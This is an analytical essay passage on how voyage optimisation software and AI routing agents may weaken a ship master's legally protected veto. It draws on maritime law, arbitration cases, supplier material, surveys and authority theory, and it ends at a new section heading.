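# Human authority kept in law but pressed by AI optimisation tools: evidence from shipping

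## The ship's master, the right to refuse, and the parties who give orders

The master, or captain, is the person in legal command of a merchant ship. International law gives the master authority to put the safety of life and the protection of the sea before any other instruction, including those from the company that owns the ship and the customer who hires it. A master may therefore veto a route they judge too dangerous. But ships also run to schedules and fuel budgets. Software now proposes many of the routes, speeds and arrival times, and shows people ashore what each departure from the proposal costs. Under these conditions, the wording of the right does not by itself determine whether the veto still changes what ships do.

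A London arbitration reported in 2025 illustrates the decision at stake. The charterers (the customers who hire a ship and direct its trade) had taken a vessel for a single trip from Terneuzen in the Netherlands to Jacksonville, Florida. They recommended the shortest route, north through the Pentland Firth between the Scottish mainland and Orkney. The master agreed and set out, but then turned back and took the longer route through the English Channel. Glover's *Case Summaries* gives the master's reason as winds of Beaufort force 9, a strong gale, and waves of more than 10 metres. The charterers claimed damages. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *London Arbitration 6/25* (2025), the tribunal had to decide whether the master's decision was justified, whether the contract permitted it, and whether the charterers could stop paying for the ship in the meantime. It dismissed the damages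 claim, finding that the safety concerns were legitimate and that the master's earlier agreement did not prevent him from changing his mind.

Now suppose that the recommendation comes from voyage optimisation software, which picks the route and speed that score best on a combined measure of fuel, time, emissions and limits on weather exposure. The weather and the law are the same as before, but the master now has a screen that shows the northern route as the best one and estimates the extra days and tonnes of fuel the southern route would take. The charterer's staff have the same screen.

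### Who employs the master, and who pays

A shipowner may run the ship or hand the work to a manager, a company that maintains the vessel and finds the crew. Either way, a time charter (a contract hiring ship and crew for a period) does not make the master the charterer's employee. In a passage that the legal database i-law reproduces, the English judge Lord Diplock described a time charter as a contract for services, which the owner provides through "the shipowner's own servants, the master and the crew".

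The New York Produce Exchange form (NYPE) shows how a ship's owner and charterer usually divide costs. It dates from 1913 and is the most widely used standard time charter for dry cargo, according to *NYPE 2015 Time Charter Party Explanatory Notes* (2021) from the Singapore Maritime Foundation, which helped to draft the 2015 edition. The owner pays for wages, insurance and upkeep. The charterer pays for the hire of the ship and normally for fuel, port charges and canal dues. The master, "although appointed by the Owners", is "under the orders and directions of the Charterers as regards employment and agency". Employment here means the commercial use of the ship, which the courts distinguish from its navigation.

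The same clause requires the master to perform each voyage with "due despatch", which SMF explains as going without delay and as quickly as circumstances and safe navigation permit. The edition discussed in Time Charters' *Utmost Despatch* (2014) uses the older phrase "the utmost despatch".

Because hire accrues by the day, the charterer in principle bears the loss from a slow voyage. *The Traps and Perils of Off-Hire Clauses* (2014), published by the shipowners' mutual insurer Steamship Mutual, describes how charterers protect themselves with clauses that stop hire in stated circumstances. One such clause, which the court quoted in *Fasterfreight Pte Ltd v Bulk Trident Shipping Ltd* (The National Archives), suspends hire when a ship deviates against the charterers' orders. Hire resumes once the ship is again as close to its destination as when it turned away.

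A longer route therefore costs the charterer hire and fuel, while a storm puts the owner's ship and the crew's lives at risk. To recover the money, the charterer has to argue that the detour breached the contract or put the ship off-hire. If the argument succeeds, the owner, who employs the master, bears the loss.

The sums are moderate. *Arbitration ruling rejects retrospective weather report in charterparty dispute*, by the law firm Lester Aldridge, summarises London Arbitration 11/25, in which a master off Japan ignored the route advised by the charterers' weather routing company. Weather routing is advice, from ashore or from software, on the best ocean route given forecast wind and waves. The charterers said the master's choice added about 320 miles, 1.192 days and 21.297 tonnes of fuel. The tribunal made the owners pay for the extra time and fuel, which would cost about $31,000 at an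 assumed hire of $15,000 a day and a fuel price of $600 a tonne.

Governments oversee ships through certificates and inspections. The *ISM Code* (International Safety Management Code) of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires every shipping company to run an audited safety management system (SMS). The flag State, where the ship is registered, or an organisation it recognises, issues one certificate to the company and another to the ship, each valid for up to five years. The flag State should withdraw the company's certificate if there is evidence of a major failure to comply. The port State, whose port the ship visits, may inspect the ship and detain it. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) notes in *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025) that port State inspectors may also check the voyage plan.

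Inside the company, the designated person ashore is meant to be the master's ally. This employee monitors the safety of each ship and has "direct access to the highest level of management". A master under pressure over a route can call this person, though how much that helps varies. IIMS's *Responsibilities and authority of a ship's master regarding the ISM Code*, an article from a marine surveyors' institute, describes ships whose crews hardly know who the designated person is, and masters who seldom dare to suggest improvements to the SMS. This is an opinion without supporting figures, but it comes from a practitioner who knows the system well.

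### SOLAS regulation V/34-1

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, protects the master against interference. IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004) introduced the present wording of the regulation, titled "Master's discretion", which has been in force since 1 July 2006. The regulation is a single sentence. The left-hand column below gives its wording in order, omitting one cross-reference that the right-hand column explains.

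| Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "The owner, the charterer, the company operating the ship" | The commercial parties. For the meaning of "company" the text refers to SOLAS regulation IX/1: the owner, or a manager or other body that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. A time charterer comes in as "the charterer". |
| "or any other person" | Everyone else, which would include a routing firm or a software supplier. A program is not a person, but the people who configure it and forward its output as an order are. |
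| "shall not prevent or restrict the master of the ship" | Outright prohibition and anything that narrows the master's choice. The regulation does not define "restrict". |
| "from taking or executing any decision which," | Both the choice and its execution. "Any" takes in route, speed, waiting for weather and staying in port. |
| "in the master's professional judgement," | The judgement that counts is the master's, not the owner's or the charterer's. "Professional" ties it to the standards of a seafarer's work, so a whim does not qualify. |
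| "is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment." | Two purposes. Damage to hull or cargo matters only where it also threatens people or the sea, and "necessary" asks for more than comfort or convenience. |

The previous version of this rule, regulation 34(3) in IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002), protected decisions necessary for "safe navigation", where the present text has "safety of life at sea". The wording probably changed because the same 2004 resolution rewrote the duty to rescue people in distress, and taking survivors on board is a decision about lives more than about navigation.

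Two parts of the sentence matter especially when software is involved. One is the word "restrict". An order to keep to the northern route, backed by a threat, plainly restricts the master. A message stating that the southern route will cost another $31,000 is harder to classify, because it forbids nothing and may be useful information. The regulation does not settle whether such a message restricts the master, and much of the pressure that an optimisation tool can exert is of this kind.

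The other is "judgement", because someone must actually have made one. In the Japanese dispute, the owners argued that a storm had justified the master's route, and six months into the dispute they produced a supporting report from another routing agency. The arbitrator rejected the report. The master had not relied on it when he chose the route, and the owners had asked for alternative routing because of a crew change, without mentioning safety. The ruling was on a contract, not on SOLAS, but in practice masters still need to record a safety reason when they act on one.

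### ISM Code section 5.2

Regulation V/34-1 bars other people from interfering with the master. Section 5.2 of the ISM Code requires the company to put the master's authority in writing. Each ship's SMS must state that authority clearly. The company "should establish" there that the master has "overriding authority" over decisions on safety and on preventing pollution, is responsible for making them, and may ask the company for help when it is needed. The Code is binding despite the word "should", because governments made it mandatory through SOLAS from 1 July 1998, according to IMO's *The International Safety Management (ISM) Code*.

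"Overriding" means that the master's decision on safety prevails over the company's procedures and any other instruction. Because the master has both authority and responsibility, a master who could have refused but did not will have to answer for the result. Responsibility was the older idea. In the guidelines in *Resolution A.647(16)* (1989), a forerunner of the Code, IMO referred to the master's "overriding responsibility" and asked companies to provide the support and authority to go with it.

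Section 5.2 of the Code binds only the company. The Code defines the company as the owner or any other body, such as the manager or the bareboat charterer (who hires a ship without a crew and runs it as its own), that has assumed responsibility for operating the ship. A time charterer ordinarily assumes no such responsibility, so Regulation V/34-1 binds it but section 5.2 does not. Routing software that the time charterer pays for can be wholly outside the safety system that the flag State audits.

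Some flag States also read section 5.2 more narrowly than its wording. MCA's *Instructions for the guidance of surveyors* (2024) tells British auditors to look for a statement that the master may depart from the SMS "in time of crisis". Cayman Islands Shipping Registry's *ISM SMS Reviews* (2026) refers to overriding authority "in a crisis". The Code contains no such limit. The difference matters for routing because the best time to avoid a storm is days before the ship meets it, when nothing on board resembles a crisis. *IMO III 12* (2026), from the Norwegian classification society DNV, reports that an IMO sub-committee began a full revision of the Code's implementation guidelines in July 2026. *Brief* (2026), from the American classification society ABS, gives 2028 as the target for completion.

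The charter and, if the parties disagree, arbitrators determine who pays for a refusal, because neither legal text does. Neither text protects the master's job afterwards, so protection against dismissal and penalties for interference have to come from other laws. Long before charterers could buy optimisation software, their contracts let them measure a master's performance and ask for a replacement. Time Charters' *Conduct of Officers; Supercargo; Sailing Directions; Log; Ventilation of Cargo* prints the NYPE clause under which a charterer dissatisfied with the captain's conduct may report this to the owners, who must investigate and "if necessary, make a change in the appointments". Another clause entitles the charterer to copies of the daily logs, which show the ship's course, distance run and fuel consumption.

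### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right, on paper, to make or veto a decision. Effective authority is the ability to change what happens by using that right, with consequences the holder can bear. The master who turned back for the English Channel had formal authority, and he also had effective authority if turning back did not lose him later work. A colleague who holds the same certificate and sails under the same SMS, but expects to lose the next contract for turning back, has only formal authority.

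A veto is real if masters use it, if using it changes the outcome, and if the master who used it does not suffer for it. All three are hard to establish. A fleet with no refusals may have charterers who never ask for anything dangerous, or masters who have learnt not to refuse, and distinguishing the two requires knowing how often a competent master had good reason to refuse. If a master logs an objection but the ship still follows the original route, the objection has changed only the record. Punishment is the hardest to see, because a company that employs masters on fixed-term contracts can punish one by not offering another contract.

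In the Terneuzen case the master used the veto, the ship took the other route, and the charterers' claim failed. But the arbitration was between the owners and the charterers, so the award does not establish whether the master kept his job. In the Japanese case the master departed from the advice and the owners paid, but the tribunal found no genuine safety reason for the departure, so the case is not evidence that a justified refusal goes unprotected. These disputes are also a biased sample, because they arise only when a master has departed from the advice. A master who had doubts but followed the recommended route creates no such dispute, and appears, if at all, in an accident report or an anonymous survey.

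### Why shipping is a useful test, and where the comparison stops

Conflicts between a master's judgement and a routing recommendation go back decades. In *The Andros Mentor*, a 1985 New York arbitration that Time Charters describes, the charterer ordered a master bound from Vancouver to the Philippines to follow a weather routing service. He instead chose a more southerly route supplied by a service that the owner had retained. It was about 688 miles longer, but he believed from earlier Pacific crossings that it would be safer and more economical. The charterer deducted hire for the extra time. The arbitrators called the master "the sole judge" of the best and safest course. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *London Arbitration 12/25* (2025) concerns, among other things, a similar dispute, in which a master sailed east of Madagascar against the advice of the charterers' routing company.

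Shipping has a right of refusal that is codified in a treaty, applies across flags and has been under commercial pressure for decades. The industry also investigates its failures in public. At its July 2026 meeting, the IMO sub-committee reviewed 59 marine safety investigation reports. DNV lists weak safety management, risk assessment and communication among the recurring problems in them. Few other occupations have both a formal right of refusal and so much documentation of what happened when people did or did not use it.

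Most of that documentation, though, predates AI tools. The master of the *Andros Mentor* had a competing recommendation from the owner's side, and his charterer deducted the hire afterwards. Current software can recalculate the route during the voyage and show the cost of departing from it before the master decides. The older evidence is a fair guide to the effects of contracts, employment and fear of reprisal, which work much as they did, but a poorer guide to whether a master can tell when the software is wrong.

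## How voyage optimisation software sets routes, speeds and arrival times

Navigators were calculating routes around the weather long before AI, using techniques such as the isochrone method, which dates from 1957. Starting from the port of departure, the navigator works out how far the ship could sail in, say, six hours on each of several headings, and joins the end points into a line. The navigator repeats this step from each new line until some tracks reach the destination, then picks the cheapest. Current voyage optimisation software does the same kind of calculation with far more inputs, often repeats it daily, and sends the result to the bridge and the office at the same time.

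*State-of-the-art optimization algorithms in weather routing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the calculation into four parts: constraints, an objective, a cost function and a search algorithm. Someone, usually not the master, has to choose the contents of each part before the master sees a route.

### From forecast to recommendation

The software starts with a forecast of wind, waves and currents and a model of the ship that predicts how much fuel it burns at a given speed in a given sea. It also needs the terms of the charter and an arrival time, which may come from a berth booking or a harbour pilot slot. *How voyage optimisation reduces fuel, emissions and risk* (2026), from the Danish supplier ZeroNorth, lists the charter's speed bands and consumption clauses among the inputs, along with the ship's exposure to the EU's carbon price. The American supplier Sofar Ocean feeds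 current hire rates and fuel prices into its voyage simulator, according to MarineLink.

The cost function turns all this into one number for each possible voyage. In slightly simplified notation from Chen and colleagues, the software minimises

J = Σ L(Pᵢ, uᵢ | wᵢ)

where Pᵢ is a waypoint (a longitude, a latitude and a time), uᵢ is the speed, heading and engine setting on the leg that follows it, wᵢ is the weather there, and L is the cost of that leg. If the company wants only to save fuel, L is the fuel burned. If it wants the lowest total cost, L has to convert tonnes, days and emissions into money, and the conversion rates are the weights. A day's delay matters to the calculation exactly as much as the price that someone has put on a day.

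Optimisation software usually treats weather limits as constraints, which rule out some routes but do not rank the rest. The search excludes land, shallow water and no-go areas, and ZeroNorth applies maximum wave height, wind limits and restricted zones in the same way. If the company sets a wave limit of six metres, a route with forecast waves of 5.8 metres is permissible. It ranks above a route with three-metre waves if it is an hour shorter, unless the software also penalises exposure to waves. Without that penalty, the software treats both wave heights as equally acceptable, though a master might see a large difference between the two routes.

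The forecast may also be wrong. Marjanović (2026), in *Weather-Aware Ship Route Optimization Considering Forecast Uncertainties*, argues that conventional routing can misjudge both arrival time and fuel use by a wide margin because it relies on a single forecast. If that forecast gives 5.8 metres, the calculation treats it as inside the limit and ignores the chance that the limit will be exceeded. Marjanović instead uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, so the calculation covers a range of possible weather. This made predicted arrival times more reliable on simulated voyages.

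The software's customer sets the weights and limits. ZeroNorth configures speed instructions, safety thresholds and risk tolerances to match company policy and charter requirements. On a chartered ship, the customer may well be the charterer. Sofar Ocean's *Wayfinder Platform* offers charterers a version that needs only the ship's registration number to start. It first uses an average for that class of ship, then adjusts to the ship's own daily reports. Where the owner does the routing, captains can edit waypoints and speed and lock the parts they want to keep. But in *Easing the Operational Load in the Maritime Industry* (2026), from the Japanese forecasting company Weathernews, a product specialist still describes captains setting their own variables for a voyage as something for the future.

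Routers rely on experience to judge some hazards because they have no numbers for them. In MarineLink's *Human Judgement Critical to Voyage Planning* (2026), a routing specialist at Sofar Ocean writes that no equation exists for the crew's anxiety and that war risk is hard to measure. Software can exclude a dangerous area from a route, but it cannot weigh the danger against $500 a day in fuel unless someone makes up a dollar value for that danger.

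The software then searches for the best route and speed. Exact algorithms, such as dynamic programming, divide the sea into a grid and find the cheapest route on it, but they require heavy computation. Heuristic algorithms use rules of thumb to reach a good answer faster, without a guarantee that it is the best. According to Sofar Ocean's *Wayfinder Voyage Optimization Demo*, its software considers hundreds of millions of options a day. ABB (2026), an engineering company, sells a routing feature that varies speed and track together, so a ship may slow down to let a storm pass instead of sailing around it. With any of these methods, the "optimal" result is the cheapest one for the forecast, ship model and prices used in the calculation.

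### Bridge, office and log

The recommendation is a list of waypoints with an engine speed, in revolutions per minute (RPM), for each leg. Sofar's routers send it to the bridge every day. Weathernews describes shore staff and captains discussing the options before the captain makes the final decision. Newer tools shorten this discussion. MarineLink's *Sofar Ocean Launches Wayfinder Explore Voyage Optimization Solution* (2026) describes a tool that lets captains or shore staff generate a route with one click, with its first fleet trials due in late 2026. The tool updates the fuel, time and cost figures with every edit, and both captains and shore staff can review each decision afterwards.

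Once a ship sails, the software compares the voyage with the recommended plan. Sofar Ocean's platform records how often each ship's master accepts a route and how closely the engine speed follows the advice. It can alert the office when a master rejects a route, or when a ship leaves its track or is heading into a tropical storm. Kongsberg, a Norwegian equipment maker, sells a tool that tracks deviations from the charter's terms and produces compliance reports, which either party could use in a dispute over hire. In *Bringing AI on to the bridge* (Strong, 2026), the innovation director of the shipowner Ardmore explains that the company calculates the time and fuel saved after every weather-routed voyage.

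### Physics, learned ship models and agents

Suppliers sell several technologies as AI, and a master has different reasons to doubt each. A physics-based model calculates the ship's resistance from the hull's shape, the propeller and the sea state. It becomes inaccurate when the ship no longer matches its drawings. Barnacles and weed alone can cut fuel efficiency by 10 to 20%, according to Weathernews.

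A machine-learned model instead estimates speed and fuel use from the ship's own records. MarineLink's *Voyage Optimization Pilot Cuts Sleipnir Vessel's Atlantic Transit by 2.5 Days* (2026) describes one that the French company Amphitrite trained on five years of data from a single crane vessel. On a winter crossing from Rotterdam to New York, it recommended a more northerly route around a developing storm, where the vessel could use the tailwinds. Ships avoid severe weather, so their records contain little of it, and such a model's predictions are probably least accurate in the conditions where a master has most reason to object.

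Most products mix the two. *AI at Sea* (Reiner, 2026) describes maritime systems as combinations of physics, optimisation, rules and machine learning. Riviera, a trade publisher, reports that the routing company Syroco uses "grey-box" models, which combine physical equations with corrections learned from sensor data. Machine learning is used less in the search for a route. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, had been applied to weather routing only a few times.

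AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks on their own, handle the work around the calculation. Weathernews has one that explains its route recommendations to captains at any hour and, on shore, answers requests such as a list of the five ships with the worst fuel efficiency. ZeroNorth (2026) went further in August with Propel, an agent that generates and updates the voyage plan, manages communication with the master and works the master's feedback into the plan. ZeroNorth's own staff had used it for three months, and three large customers, including the commodity trader Cargill, were getting early access.

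ZeroNorth promises to keep "the operator in the loop", but the operator is a person ashore. A master who dislikes the route may therefore have to raise the objection with a program first. That could be an improvement, since a program can respond at any hour and does not get angry. But it cannot waive the arrival time, and ZeroNorth does not specify in its announcement when the program must pass an objection to a person. Reiner finds little hard performance data for generative AI at sea.

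### What a detour costs on the screen

A simple example shows how the weights produce both a speed and a price for disobeying it. Take a ship that burns 40 tonnes of fuel a day at 14 knots, and assume that daily fuel use rises with the cube of speed:

F(v) = 40 × (v/14)³ tonnes a day

In this example, a ship burns about 25.2 tonnes of fuel a day at 12 knots on a voyage of 4,200 nautical miles. Fuel costs $600 a tonne, and a day of the ship's time costs $20,000. The example ignores load, hull condition and weather, which also affect real consumption.

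| Voyage | Days | Fuel (tonnes) | Fuel cost | Time cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 knots | 12.50 | 500 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| Direct, 12 knots | 14.58 | 367 | $220,400 | $291,700 | $512,100 |
| 200-mile detour, 12 knots | 15.28 | 385 | $230,900 | $305,600 | $536,500 |
| 200-mile detour, same arrival as direct at 12 knots | 14.58 | 422 | $253,400 | $291,700 | $545,100 |

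Slowing from 14 knots to 12 saves about 133 tonnes of fuel, worth about $79,600, and adds 2.08 days, which cost about $41,700 at $20,000 a day. Of these two speeds, the software would recommend 12 knots. If the daily price doubled to $40,000, the extra time would cost $83,300 and 14 knots would be cheaper, even with the same ship and sea conditions.

If the master wants to sail 200 miles further to avoid bad weather, the detour costs about $24,400 at 12 knots, and a dashboard can show that figure beside the override. If the ship also has to keep a berth booking whose arrival time nobody may change, it must speed up to about 12.6 knots for the whole voyage, and the detour costs $33,000, about a third more.

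The figure also depends on the comparison. The master's detour cost $24,400 more than the direct route would have at 12 knots, but $13,500 less than it would have at 14 knots. The example also assumes that the direct route is calm. If bad weather would have held the ship to 8 knots for a day, avoiding it recovers about $11,700 of the cost of the detour. A good system includes this slowing in its estimate, but the accuracy depends on how well it can forecast the storm and the ship's behaviour in it.

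ZeroNorth reports a median accuracy above 90% for its fuel models. A 10% error on the 12-knot voyage would be about 37 tonnes of fuel, or $22,000, which is nearly the cost of the detour. Much of this error would cancel out when comparing two routes for the same ship in similar seas, but less would cancel out if only one route went through a storm.

### How suppliers describe the master's role

Suppliers all say that the software only advises. ZeroNorth writes in *The human navigator, amplified* (2026) that the final decision "remains firmly with the Master", who has complete autonomy to modify a suggested route. When the master makes a decision because of the weather, the platform helps to quantify its effect in terms that shore teams understand. On another page, the company words this slightly differently, saying that final decisions rest with "the vessel's command and operations teams"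 and that the system does no more than put a figure on the effect of a master's decision to reject a route.

This account comes from the company's own marketing material. It is probably accurate about the program, which cannot force a master to follow a route, but it leaves out what the shore team does with the number. The difference between the two wordings also matters, because "operations teams" may include people ashore who have no authority over safety at sea. ZeroNorth's *A holistic approach to weather advisory* describes the company's advisers, who are former masters and meteorologists, as "securing that the voyage plans are followed". That can mean persuading a master with good evidence, which is still a different task from only informing the master's decision.

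ZeroNorth's *Building trust in voyage optimisation through context* (2025) warns that a route given without reasons leads either to rejection or to "blind compliance without full confidence". It recommends showing the forecast and separating strict safety limits from flexible commercial targets. Separating them at least lets the master know which numbers are open to argument.

### How widely companies use it, and how often masters follow it

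Adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. Stevens, in *What 79% of operators are missing about their optimisation tools*, reports a 2026 survey by the research firm Thetius in which 75% of respondents had speed, RPM or power optimisation on most or all of their ships. Riviera asked webinar attendees how they optimise routes, and 13% said they used advanced AI, 54% traditional weather routing and 33% manual planning. The two results are compatible, since a fleet can optimise its engine speeds and still plan its routes by hand. Neither source gives the number of people who answered, and webinar audiences are self-selected.

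Figures for how often masters follow the advice come from suppliers, or from surveys published with them. The highest are from Sofar. *Realised savings depend on execution, not just optimisation* (Hechmann, June 2026) describes a large dry bulk operator whose ships made 1,400 voyages in 2025 with about 80% adherence to RPM advice and 84% to route suggestions. Three other clients accepted every route suggestion in May 2026. The Thetius survey was published in *Precision in Motion*, a joint report with DeepSea Technologies, which supplies speed automation. In that survey, 42% of respondents thought that ships followed recommended speed or propulsion profiles quite or very closely, 46% answered "somewhat" and 12% "only occasionally". The two sets of figures are compatible because Sofar counts suggestions on its own platform, while Thetius collected impressions across the industry.

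Ships depart from the advice mostly for mundane reasons. Hechmann lists forecasts that did not match conditions at sea, unrealistic engine speeds and advice that arrived two days late, and concludes that low adherence reflects poor advice more than stubborn masters. In the Thetius survey, 42% named weather as a cause of deviation, 21% requests from charterers or operators and 13% crew discretion. Yet Stevens reports that 54% of the same respondents, many of them shore managers, named human or crew behaviour as the main limit on what optimisation achieves. Some of what the office records as crew behaviour may be the master's judgement about the weather.

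None of these figures can show whether a veto works, because an acceptance rate of 84% could mean either that the routes are good or that masters have stopped objecting.

The nearest independent evidence comes from a small study, *Can Crew Onboard Ships Be Incentivised to Go Green?* (Rehmatulla, Iyer and Nameghi, 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 people, nine of them captains, and a survey of 42 more. One captain described "little autonomy with weather routing". Another said that departures of up to half a knot from the ordered speed were tolerated. An engineer disagreed, insisting that the master has the final word. The researchers suggest a term that reconciles these accounts, "answerable autonomy", meaning that masters can reject the advice but must justify doing so to people ashore. They do not claim that their findings generalise, and they studied fuel saving, not safety, though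 they did find that masters have considerably more freedom when safety is concerned.

### Target, default, visibility and timing

A veto is a response to a proposal, and the software can influence the decision at four points before any master considers using one.

The arrival time, the speed range and the price of a day are set before the software calculates its first route. A master can reject a route and still have to meet the arrival time used to calculate it. Stevens, in *Why optimised voyages don't always deliver*, describes crews who hurry across the Atlantic because they fear missing a pilot slot, then arrive half a day early and anchor. They ignore the recommended speed but still sail with the arrival target in mind.

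The recommended route is the default. A master needs no reason to follow it but must give the office one for rejecting it, even when the alternative is equally good. Automation strengthens this effect because some systems now adjust the ship's speed themselves under the crew's supervision, so the recommendation takes effect unless somebody intervenes. In the Thetius survey, 67% of respondents rated such systems very or extremely valuable, although 58% had little or no familiarity with them.

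The cost of a detour in dollars and hours is visible at once, but the damage it prevented is not, because it never happened. Sofar Ocean's *How Wayfinder measures voyage optimization gains* separates "delivered" gains, which a ship would have made by following all the advice, from "realized" gains, which it made from the advice it did follow. The company invites operators to consider what they "may have left on the table". A justified storm detour would count towards the difference just as a careless one would, unless someone ashore told them apart. One captain told Rehmatulla and colleagues that three months after a new system arrives, "you're going to be asked how much you've saved". The voyage records can also protect a master, because they preserve the forecast that was on the screen when he or she turned away.

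**Timing.** Ardmore's director describes the advice as small and frequent, for instance a course change an hour earlier than the crew would have chosen. No single change that small looks worth refusing, but after a day of them the safer route can be much longer. DeepSea Technologies' *Compliance and operational variance* describes updating speed or power settings every two hours or more. Few masters could examine each update properly while running a ship. Early advice can also help the master. Weathernews offers shore staff an agent that can list the ships at high risk of severe weather over the next three days, which leaves time to change the route while the detour is still short.

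## Theory: why a veto kept in law can go unused

A master who has no time to check every update from the routing software still has the right to reject any of them. Long before ships used such software, economists described this problem in companies whose directors approve nearly everything their managers propose.

### Approving what one cannot check

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. In their model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent looks for projects and recommends one. At least three projects are available, and they look the same until somebody investigates. Some would do serious damage, so neither party would pick one at random. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him,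 perhaps because it means less work or a better career. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal can expect αB, where α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the agent's choice also suits her.

Both parties decide how hard to investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises more and more steeply, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite and ignores the recommendation. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because αB is better than nothing and a guess of her own might land on a harmful project. Her expected payoff is

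u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Here E·B comes from the decisions she makes using her own knowledge, and (1 − E)·e·α·B comes from the proposals she "rubber-stamps". She has the same formal authority in both cases.

On a ship, the master is the principal for safety decisions, and the software and the people who set its weights act as the agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the same reasoning to commercial AI in general, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

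Suppose, for illustration, that the master can properly assess 20% of the software's recommendations, that the software has adequate information for 95%, and that a fully informed master would agree with it 90% of the time. The master then decides on personal knowledge in 20% of cases, and the software's proposal goes through unchecked in 76% (0.8 × 0.95). In a tenth of those unchecked cases, or about 7.6% of all cases, the ship follows a route that the master would have rejected with better information. This happens without anyone overruling the master, whose overriding authority is still confirmed in the ship's documents.

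Time pressure increases the share of unchecked approvals. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with too many decisions to supervise loses real authority, and that one facing an urgent decision investigates only briefly. Good advice has a similar effect. The principal's best level of investigation satisfies

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E)

The left-hand side is the benefit of a little more checking, and it shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or its interests move closer to the principal's. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model to a person working with an AI. They find that a more capable AI reduces the person's effort to stay informed, even when the person keeps the right to decide. In the simplest version of their model, that effort equals 1 minus the product of the AI's capability and the degree to which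 its choices suit the person. If that degree is 0.8, raising the AI's capability from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the person's effort from 0.6 to 0.28. They conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI, because people then stay alert. Few shipowners would buy a worse forecast for that reason, but a master who has stopped checking routes in calm months will be out of practice when conditions turn dangerous.

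Deferring is still often correct. A routing service has forecasts for the whole ocean, so if it sends the ship around a storm that has not yet formed, a master who refuses because the sea looks calm is making a mistake. Deferring makes sense when the software has better information about what matters to the choice and its cost function weighs losses roughly as the master would. However good the forecast, deferring stops making sense when the master knows of a problem the software does not account for, such as a shifting cargo, an unreliable engine or an exhausted crew, or when the weights are wrong, as in software that treats waves of 5.8 metres and 3 metres as equally acceptable.

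A master who cannot judge a route can still demand evidence for it. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole sketch in a footnote, one of the plausible projects would harm the principal, so she withholds approval until the agent produces verifiable information that rules out the harmful project. Similarly, a master could refuse any route that comes without the forecast wave heights, their uncertainty and the next-best alternative. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) applies a similar test to research, treating human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. It adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

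Goodwill may not be enough to secure that evidence. Aghion and Tirole find that when interests differ widely, an agent may hold back information because a well-informed principal would overrule him. A charterer's routing desk would have the same motive to leave out the safer alternative, so the contract or the SMS probably needs to require the desk to disclose it.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested the model in a laboratory game played for money. When the payoffs changed, behaviour moved in the predicted directions but not by the predicted amounts. People with the right to decide put more effort into gathering information than was profitable, and they gave the right away in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have paid. Between 30% and 50% of those without the right made no effort, although a little would have earned them money. Masters who feel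 in charge may therefore check more routes than the model implies, and masters who feel that the office decides may stop checking altogether.

The model also assumes that the principal can overrule the agent without risk to herself. A ship's master, however, is an employee whom the company can replace, so even a well-informed master may approve a bad route for fear of losing the job.

### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

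In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) looks at whole organisations instead of single decisions. He pictures work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push the work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to do it with less effort. People constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules, and the two pressures turn this variation into a steady drift towards the safety limit.

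People get little warning of the drift because hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so breaching one has no immediate effect. The danger created by one person's shortcut also depends on shortcuts that others have taken elsewhere, which that person usually cannot see.

Rasmussen's main maritime example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His diagram of the causes covers the shipyard, the harbour, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the crew. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had reduced the ship's stability. The company had moved the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the different berth changed the docking procedure, and its operations managers had put the crew under time pressure. The captain's planning is one entry in the diagram. Each decision-maker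 was trying to save money or time in their own area, and nobody presented their combined decisions to the captain as one proposal he could refuse.

A gradual drift toward smaller safety margins limits what any veto can do, because a master can refuse only a specific order. Optimisation software could speed up this drift. Crews used to learn by trial and error which margins they could trim, but an optimiser searches for the cheapest permitted route every day. If the software treats waves only as a limit, it will use all the room that limit allows, so the ship's margin depends on where the limit is set and who may change it.

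The same software could also make the limits of safe operation visible and let people learn to cope near them, the remedy Rasmussen considered most promising. He thought that working close to a known limit might be safer than relying on a wide margin that shrinks unnoticed. Safety campaigns counteract cost pressure only while they last, and he expected people to adapt to safety improvements in ways that cancel them out, citing radar as one example. If he was right, companies may use better forecasts to route ships closer to storms.

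The evidence for this account comes mostly from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and from court reports on them. This material leaves out companies that faced the same pressure without drifting, and after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a safety margin that someone had reduced. The account is therefore more convincing as a description than as a prediction. A direct test would measure how close a fleet's routes came to its wave limits in comparable weather before and after it adopted the software. A steady margin under rising commercial pressure would count against Rasmussen's account.

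### Blame for the person with the last word

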